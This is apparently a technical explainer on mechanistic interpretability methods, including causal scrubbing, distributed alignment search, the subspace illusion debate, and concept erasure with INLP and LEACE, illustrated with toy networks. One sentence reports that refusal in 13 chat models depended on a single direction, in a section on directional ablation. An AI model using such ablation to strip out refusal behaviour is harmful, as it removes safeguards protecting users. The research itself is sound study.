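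Under the hypothesis that H1 carries only the first input of the two-neuron network, we can draw the second input at random when we compute H1, and likewise the first input when we compute H2. On input 11, H1 is then 0.94 or 0.60, and H2 is 0.94 or 1.28. Three of the four combinations still give True, but an H1 of 0.60 with an H2 of 0.94 gives an O of −0.26 and the answer False. The other three inputs always give False, which is correct. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75% on input 11 and to 94% overall. Causal scrubbing reveals the same flaw as the interchange interventions did.

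The two tests can disagree because causal scrubbing never gives a variable a different value. Suppose we add a third neuron that copies the first input but has no connection to O, and someone claims the network can answer True only when this neuron is on. Causal scrubbing replaces the neuron's value with an identical one, so the score doesn't fall. An interchange intervention would reveal the mistake. With base 11 and source 01, it switches the neuron off, which changes the algorithm's answer to False, but the network still answers True.

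Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the full hypothesis. It checks whether inputs that are equivalent according to the algorithm are also equivalent for the network, so some wrong hypotheses can pass. The score is an average over inputs, so improvements on some can hide errors on others.

Calling a part of the network irrelevant means that its activations contain no information the task requires. The network may still depend on the usual size of those activations, which setting them to zero would disturb. The method therefore replaces them with activations from random inputs, which stay within the normal range and remove only the connection to the current input.

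Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. A researcher can start with a vague hypothesis like this and make it more specific step by step, noting when the score drops.

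### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what an IIA of 70% would mean. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description of a network that does something else. The 2021 study dealt with this by looking for a set of examples on which the algorithm worked perfectly, but a single failed swap excludes an example from that set. Pîslar and colleagues instead allow several algorithms to describe the same network, each for different inputs.

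The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They tested seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable. Three store one input number (x, y or z), three store the sum of two numbers, and the last stores the full sum. The last algorithm is trivial because it implies only that the answer depends on what is in the layer. For each algorithm and layer, they searched for a 256-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that behaved like the intermediate variable.

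In the first four layers, Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the full sum. In between, every algorithm except the trivial one was only partly accurate. Of the pairwise sums, x + y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 has processed x but not z when it reaches y. They conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs in these middle layers.

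To combine the algorithms, Pîslar and colleagues first choose a minimum IIA. For each algorithm, they then search for the largest group of inputs on which it reaches that minimum. They assign the largest of these groups to its algorithm and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial algorithm. They measure the strength of the resulting description by the share of inputs that the non-trivial algorithms cover, which generally falls as the minimum IIA rises.

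The gains were clearest in a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (x and not y)". When the researchers required an IIA of 100%, each single algorithm they compared covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%.

When they required an IIA of only 80%, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own. Some of these algorithms evaluate the expression as written, while others first rewrite it as an equivalent one by moving the outer "not" inside the brackets. An IIA of 80% on this task is therefore compatible with two quite different procedures.

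The search for a combined algorithm assigns inputs to algorithms using the same swaps that determine the final score, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the description to the results. The search also gives no general rule for which algorithm the network will use on a new input, so it can't predict the result of a swap there. To make that prediction, a researcher would need to state a rule, such as that the network adds x and y first whenever x is 3 or less, and test it on inputs not used to choose it.

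## Finding the subspace that carries a variable

The two-neuron network failed one of its 16 swaps because the map assigned each variable to a single neuron. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the map by training instead of relying on the researcher's guess. The researcher still states the algorithm and chooses a site, but assumes only that the variable sits in some linear subspace of the site's activations, such as a line or a plane, rather than in particular neurons.

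### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Rotating an activation describes it in new coordinates without losing any information. Each new coordinate is the activation's projection on a direction that can mix many neurons. DAS swaps some of these coordinates instead of swapping neurons:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record both activations at the chosen site.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
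3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the network compute its answer.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer.

The researcher repeats this over many pairs of inputs. Only R changes, and the network's own weights stay fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. When k is 1, steps 2 to 4 reduce to a single formula, where v is a direction of unit length:

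h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the two-neuron network, the right R undoes the 20-degree rotation of the inputs:

Y1 = 0.940 H1 + 0.342 H2 = x1

Y2 = −0.342 H1 + 0.940 H2 = x2

The swap that failed had base 01 and source 11:

| State | H1 | H2 | Y1 | Y2 | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 01 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | −1.20 |
| Source 11 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Base with H1 swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.26 |
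| Base with Y1 swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

Swapping H1 creates a state that no input produces. Swapping Y1 always produces the state for the source's first input and the base's second input, so the network outputs the right answer for that combination. All 16 swaps of Y1 therefore agree with the algorithm.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The network takes four objects, w, x, y and z, as input and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does, which can be written as (w = x) = (y = z). For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The natural algorithm works out the two equalities first and then compares them.

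They trained a small three-layer network to do this perfectly. In its first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100%. The best map made of whole neurons reached 73%, where chance is about 50%. In the third layer, DAS did little better than chance.

A perfect score doesn't show what the subspace contains. The subspace could hold the objects w and x themselves, because copying both would also copy whether they are equal. To test this, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for w = x to find a part that carried the identity of w. This rotation reached an IIA of 51%, so the subspace seems to hold whether w and x are equal, but not the objects themselves.

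The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and BERT had to decide whether the first sentence entailed the second. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The algorithm stores whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS matched both variables in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%, but a second rotation split the entailment subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT had stored the two words separately and may not have compared them yet. A site can therefore get a perfect IIA for a variable when it holds only the inputs needed to compute that variable.

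These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, so some of the fit could be due to chance. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained, randomly initialized networks. It didn't raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network contains some directions that happen to have the desired effect.

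### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number instead. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source. A learned boundary separates high weights from low ones and sharpens during training until every weight is 0 or 1.

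They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms that would solve the task:

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
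| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits as one interval | 72% | About 60% |

The first two algorithms fit Alpaca about as well as its accuracy allows. They are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first. The match was best around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and the variables appeared again at the last token of the prompt. Each variable took up 5% to 10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or a few hundred directions rather than one.

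The transfer tests are better evidence than the scores themselves. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94% with those limits and 95% with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The map also still worked when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the requested answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

A control experiment applied Boundless DAS to a model of the same size with random weights. The random model reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the more common answer. Boundless DAS could also find a subspace that made the random model produce "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But on the transfer tests, the random model's IIA fell to 0%.

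### The subspace illusion

DAS chooses directions by their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can have the desired effect even if the unmodified network doesn't seem to use it. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1:

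output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy values from a run on x = 5:

| What we copy | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
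| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation's projection on it is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run, and the difference comes entirely from unit 1. To match the source projection, the patch has to add 2 to both units. This changes the output because it moves unit 2 away from 0, which no input does. Copying both units in full has no effect on the output, even though the diagonal lies in the plane they span.

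The same conditions exist in transformer MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the indirect-object task ("John gave a drink to"). It lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues looked for one direction that carries the name's position among the MLP's neurons, and one in the residual stream just after the layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names:

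| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model gives the wrong name a higher score on average. The idle part is the component that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the name movers' queries. The effect in the MLP depends mostly on this idle part and disappears when the whole layer is patched. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It is also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means identical directions).

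Makelov and colleagues could find an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

They also found directions in GPT-2 XL along which patching makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's weight edits by intervening along a single direction, but this stopped working when they removed the idle part of that direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

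### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but object to calling them illusions. They point out that the three-unit network has another valid description. We can replace units 1 and 2 with two new coordinates, the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane. The diagonal then contributes x to the output, the perpendicular direction contributes −x, and unit 3 contributes x:

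output = x − x + x

Patching the diagonal replaces the first x. In this description, the diagonal carries the input, but another direction normally cancels it. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a fact about the network that a good method should be able to find.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes a direction's idle part. For unit 3, the test splits (0, 0, 1) into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The unit therefore fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. Wu and colleagues explain that activations can vary with the input in directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction will often have an idle part too.

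The 20% depends on how we scale the remaining part. A patch along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make unit 3 look worse, but after rescaling the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. The diagonal also passes, because in a network with one output, removing the idle part of any direction leaves the same line. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than unit 3 does. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction here. An MLP with 768 outputs has less of this problem, so the toy example doesn't refute the GPT-2 results.

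Wu and colleagues also object to those results because the MLP direction changed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their replication, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects of this size would change the answer.

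The evidence on facts is weaker because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An algorithm that returns the source's answer would fit that pair perfectly, and the direction might not work for any other fact.

Both groups found the name's position in GPT-2's residual stream and little sign of it in the MLP. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version of the original paper published in 2024. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction carries a variable if something else always cancels its effect. Such a direction can be useful for controlling the model. But if the goal is to explain how the unmodified model gets its answer, patching the whole MLP gives good evidence that the information takes another route. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, because everything that earlier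 layers add at that position has to pass through it.

A later study, *Parasite Features* (2026), finds that linear maps can also imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one of the study's tasks, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### What an unrestricted map can match

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the definition rules out almost nothing unless the map is restricted. Under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it.

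The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. Take an algorithm that first checks whether the two inputs are equal, then answers True if they are equal and the first input is true. Its answers are always right, but the network merely computes a weighted sum and has no obvious step that compares the inputs. Now add one step to the map. After undoing the 20-degree rotation, replace Y2 with 1 − Y2 whenever Y1 is below 0.5:

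| Input | Y1 | Y2 | New second coordinate | Are the inputs equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Applying the extra step a second time restores the original values, so the map is reversible. If we swap the new coordinate and map back, we always get a state that a real input produces, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all 16 pairs. The equality algorithm now has the same perfect IIA as the one that stores x1 and x2.

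No single direction can do this. With base 10, the sources 00 and 11 should both change the answer to True, and source 01 should not. But when we patch along a direction, source 01 changes O by the sum of the changes from 00 and 11, so it would change the answer to True as well.

The general proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
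- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions usually hold in practice, although the third can fail in theory. Their proof shows only that a perfect map exists. Constructing the map requires complete information about the network and its activations, and they describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

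They also tested whether such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks as the maps. On the equality task, linear maps again did much worse in the third layer, but non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so a researcher using them would no longer see that the first layer is special. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA.

For the indirect-object task, they compared Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that stores which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in untrained models of every size. These maps could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA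 from the start of training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

A high IIA from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that the network follows the algorithm. Testing a map on different inputs can show that its high IIA doesn't generalize, as it did for the random model in the Alpaca study. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, IIA was low.

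Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. If it doesn't, linear maps may miss real structure, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers debated the same question about probes without resolving it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any system can count as carrying out almost any computation. Philosophers had hoped that requiring the right causal structure would solve this problem.

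### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even without flexible maps, a perfect score can fail to identify one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

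The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR on one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, mapping the variables to groups of neurons without any rotation. They found 159 different maps with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits and found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

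Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such map. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further.

These networks are tiny, with only four basic inputs each, so there are few distinct swaps that could rule out a wrong explanation. Nobody can do the same count in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't remove the problem.

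They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs stricter criteria. They suggest that the dispute over the subspace illusion also depends on which of these goals one chooses. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

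### Months, weekdays and circles

A variable encoded in a linear subspace may take up more than one direction. Language models arrange the months in a circle, as they do the days of the week. Suppose January is at 30 degrees on a unit circle, February at 60, and so on. Then March is at (0, 1) and June is at (−1, 0). If we run a prompt about March and copy only the first coordinate from June, we get (−1, 1). This point is outside the circle, at an angle halfway between April and May. To change March into June, we have to copy both coordinates.

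In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with an IIA above 95% for each. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the answer's subspace reached nearly 100%. The model therefore appears to combine the two quantities at this layer.

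The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours. These were the largest sizes the researchers tried, so they don't measure how many dimensions the variables need.

Feucht and colleagues found that a model asked which month is six months after August adds ordinary numbers rather than moving six steps around a circle of months. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The copied activation also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

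The model does use circles for the addition, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 12. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees. With a period of 10, 4 and 14 are both at 144 degrees, so this circle records only the last digit. With a period of 20, 4 and 14 are on opposite sides, at 72 and 252 degrees. Each circle needs two probes, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine.

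The circle of months is easy to find at the word "August" in every layer. At the last token, where the model does the calculation, probes can't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. Probes for the number circles, trained only on addition, transferred to the other tasks. Feucht and colleagues could shift the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by moving the activations to the angles for a different sum. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to do this, which suggests that these features alone may not determine the answer.

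## Removing a direction from the activations

Copying a coordinate from another run shows whether a new value there changes the answer. Researchers can also delete the coordinate and check whether the behaviour survives. For a direction r of unit length, they measure an activation's projection on it, r · h, and subtract that much of the direction:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

The result has a projection of zero on r and is otherwise the same. Anyone who removes a concept this way assumes that it lies along one direction, or a few, rather than in particular neurons. They also need a way to find the direction, and many of the problems arise in that step.

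### Erasing what a probe finds

A researcher can train a linear probe for a property and project the probe's direction out of the activations. A second probe trained on what is left can often still predict the property, because the first direction rarely captures all the information about it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

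Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT needs. They removed a property from BERT's final activations and let it predict the word at each position. BERT could see the words in this version of the test, so it normally got 94% right. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The figures are percentages, apart from the number of directions:

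| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76 | 11 | 738 | 7 | 12 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 90 | 13 | 585 | 12 | 56 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92 | 32 | 264 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of named entity | 94 | 86 | 133 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 59 | 36 | 94 | 94 |
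| End of a phrase | 83 | 59 | 22 | 94 | 94 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words slightly better with that information removed. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that a probe can find and the rest of the network doesn't need. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

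The result for grammatical roles is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, the two kinds of removal gave exactly the same accuracy, 4.67%. In another check, they attached the correct label to each erased activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for five of the properties but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the grammatical roles.

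### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that every linear probe for a concept fails exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. A linear probe's average score on a group depends only on the group's average activation, so if the average activations match, the average scores match too. No linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same output. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual ones for training linear classifiers.

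For a yes-or-no concept, making the averages match means removing a single direction, the difference in means:

difference in means = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Plain projection along this direction meets the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also meets it, while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It does this by accounting for how the coordinates vary together.

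The two-neuron network illustrates the difference, once we rotate its activations back so that Y1 = x1 and Y2 = x2. Suppose we want to erase x1, and we have eight examples in which the inputs usually agree: three each of 00 and 11, and one each of 10 and 01. The average (Y1, Y2) is (1, 0.75) when x1 is true and (0, 0.25) when it is false, so the difference in means is (1, 0.5). It has a Y2 component because the inputs are correlated.

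| Input | Examples | Before | After plain projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| 10 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| 01 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 11 | 3 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.75) |

After either method, the examples with x1 true have the same average as those with x1 false. Both methods subtract a multiple of (1, 0.5), but they compute the multiple differently. Plain projection uses the projection on the tilted direction, which also depends on x2. LEACE computes the multiple from the correlations. Because Y1 alone identifies x1, it subtracts (Y1 − 0.5) times (1, 0.5). The average squared distance moved is 0.80 for plain projection and 0.31 for LEACE. LEACE also keeps the overall average at (0.5, 0.5), while plain projection shifts it.

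Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that plain projection along the difference in means is the same as LEACE when the data are standardised, meaning that every coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The LEACE formula implies a slightly wider condition, under which the two agree, apart from the shift in the average, whenever the direction is a principal axis of the data. Raw activations don't generally meet either condition, so plain projection tends to change them more than necessary.

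### Amnesic probing with gentler erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. The table gives word prediction accuracy, with the result of removing equally many random directions in brackets:

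| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Part of speech (fine) | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so we can't conclude anything about grammar from those two results. With the other two methods, removing the chosen directions always did more damage. BERT seems to use all three properties, but erasing grammatical roles lowers its performance by between 7 and 15 percentage points, not 87.

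The choice of erasure method can also change where a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, after removing 360 dimensions. LEACE removed 17, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Probes detected part of speech best in earlier layers, again not where erasing it did the most damage.

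Because LEACE changes the activations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They measured the number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of text (lower is better). Erasing part of speech raised this number from 0.69 to 1.73 in LLaMA 7B, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, which ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, so using that eraser would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech.

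Even LEACE may exaggerate how much some models rely on a concept. Erasing part-of-speech information raised Pythia 6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. Losing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

### What other readers can still recover

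The summary "no linear classifier can recover the concept" slightly overstates the guarantee. In the eight examples above, LEACE leaves every Y1 at 0.5, so all the remaining information is in Y2. Guessing that x1 is true whenever Y2 is above 0.5 gives six correct answers out of eight, compared with four for blind guessing. This is consistent with the theorem because the two wrong cases are three times as far from the threshold as the six right ones, and a convex loss penalises distant errors enough to cancel the gain. A probe trained in the usual way would therefore learn nothing.

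A reader that isn't restricted to one threshold can recover x1 perfectly, because x1 is true when Y2 is −0.25 or 0.75 and false when Y2 is 0.25 or 1.25. A reader that already knows x2 needs only one threshold. For instance, when x2 is false, Y2 is −0.25 if x1 is true and 0.25 if x1 is false.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of leak in the vectors that image models compute for chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung, but could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if a concept is correlated with the diagnosis, no eraser can match the averages for patients with and without the concept, both overall and within each diagnosis, while preserving linear information about the diagnosis. They also note that the guarantee applies only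 to the data used to fit the eraser, since averages on new data will differ a little.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested whether non-linear classifiers could recover gender from biographies and race from social media posts after erasure. With the best earlier method tested, the classifiers still did 8 to 14 percentage points better than guessing the most common label. The earlier methods included INLP and several non-linear erasers, but not LEACE. With Akbari and colleagues' own non-linear eraser, the classifiers did about as well as guessing the most common label.

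*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a non-linear eraser would remove a concept completely and preserve everything else, though training isn't guaranteed to satisfy them. Belrose and colleagues doubt that this is possible in general without knowing how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it is probably at least as hard as reading it.

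The layers after the intervention are non-linear, so they can use information in forms that no linear probe can detect. If a behaviour persists after LEACE, the network may still be using the concept in one of these forms.

### Directional ablation at one site or everywhere

Many recent studies use directional ablation, which removes one direction rather than trying to erase everything that probes can find. They apply the projection formula with that direction, often the difference in means, and measure the change in behaviour. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in each of 13 chat models, refusal depended on one direction.

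Researchers can ablate a direction at one site or at every layer and token position. If they ablate it at only one site, later layers may write the same component back. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed a direction associated with the choice between Chinese and English from one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B at a time. On Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters in the model's output were Chinese without ablation. Ablation in the early and middle layers barely changed this share, but ablation at layer 24 reduced it to 18%. The model may still have used the direction in those earlier layers, because later layers could have restored it. Ablating the direction everywhere prevents this, but it also deletes anything else the network represents along that direction. In either case, other parts of the network may compensate through self-repair.

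The formula sets the projection to zero, which can lie far outside its normal range, as it can for a single neuron. Mean ablation sets the projection to its average instead, where μ is the average activation:

h′ = h − (r · h) r + (r · μ) r

Every input then has the same projection, which removes the distinction with a smaller change on average. However, a value between "absent" and "present" may also be unusual for the network.

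### A direction that is neither input

The inputs we compare determine whether a difference in means isolates a concept. Suppose we want the direction for x1 in the two-neuron network, but our contrast set contains only 00 and 11. The activation is (0, 0) on input 00 and (0.60, 1.28) on input 11, so the difference in means is (0.60, 1.28). Scaling it to unit length gives r = (0.42, 0.91).

This direction is the sum of the directions for x1 and x2, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. An activation's projection on it is 0.71 times the number of true inputs:

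| Input | Projection on r | O normally | O with projection set to 0 | O with projection set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.52 | −1.46 | −0.52 |
| 01 | 0.71 | −1.20 | −2.14 | −1.20 |
| 11 | 1.41 | 0.08 | −1.80 | −0.86 |

Both kinds of ablation keep O below 0 on every input, so the network never answers True. Adding the full difference in means to the activation for 00 turns it into the activation for 11, so the network answers True. A researcher would have evidence that the direction is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and might conclude that it represents x1. A researcher looking for x2 would have the same evidence.

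More ablation wouldn't expose the mistake, because removing the actual direction for x1 also stops the model from answering True. Swapping projections between runs would expose it. If the direction carried x1, copying the projection from a run on input 10 into a run on 01 would change the answer to True. Here the two projections are equal, so the answer stays the same.

A balanced contrast set avoids the problem. The average activation over inputs 10 and 11 minus the average over inputs 00 and 01 is (0.94, 0.34), which is exactly the direction for x1, because x2 is true equally often in both groups. Researchers working with text can balance only the differences they have thought of.

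### Sentiment along one direction

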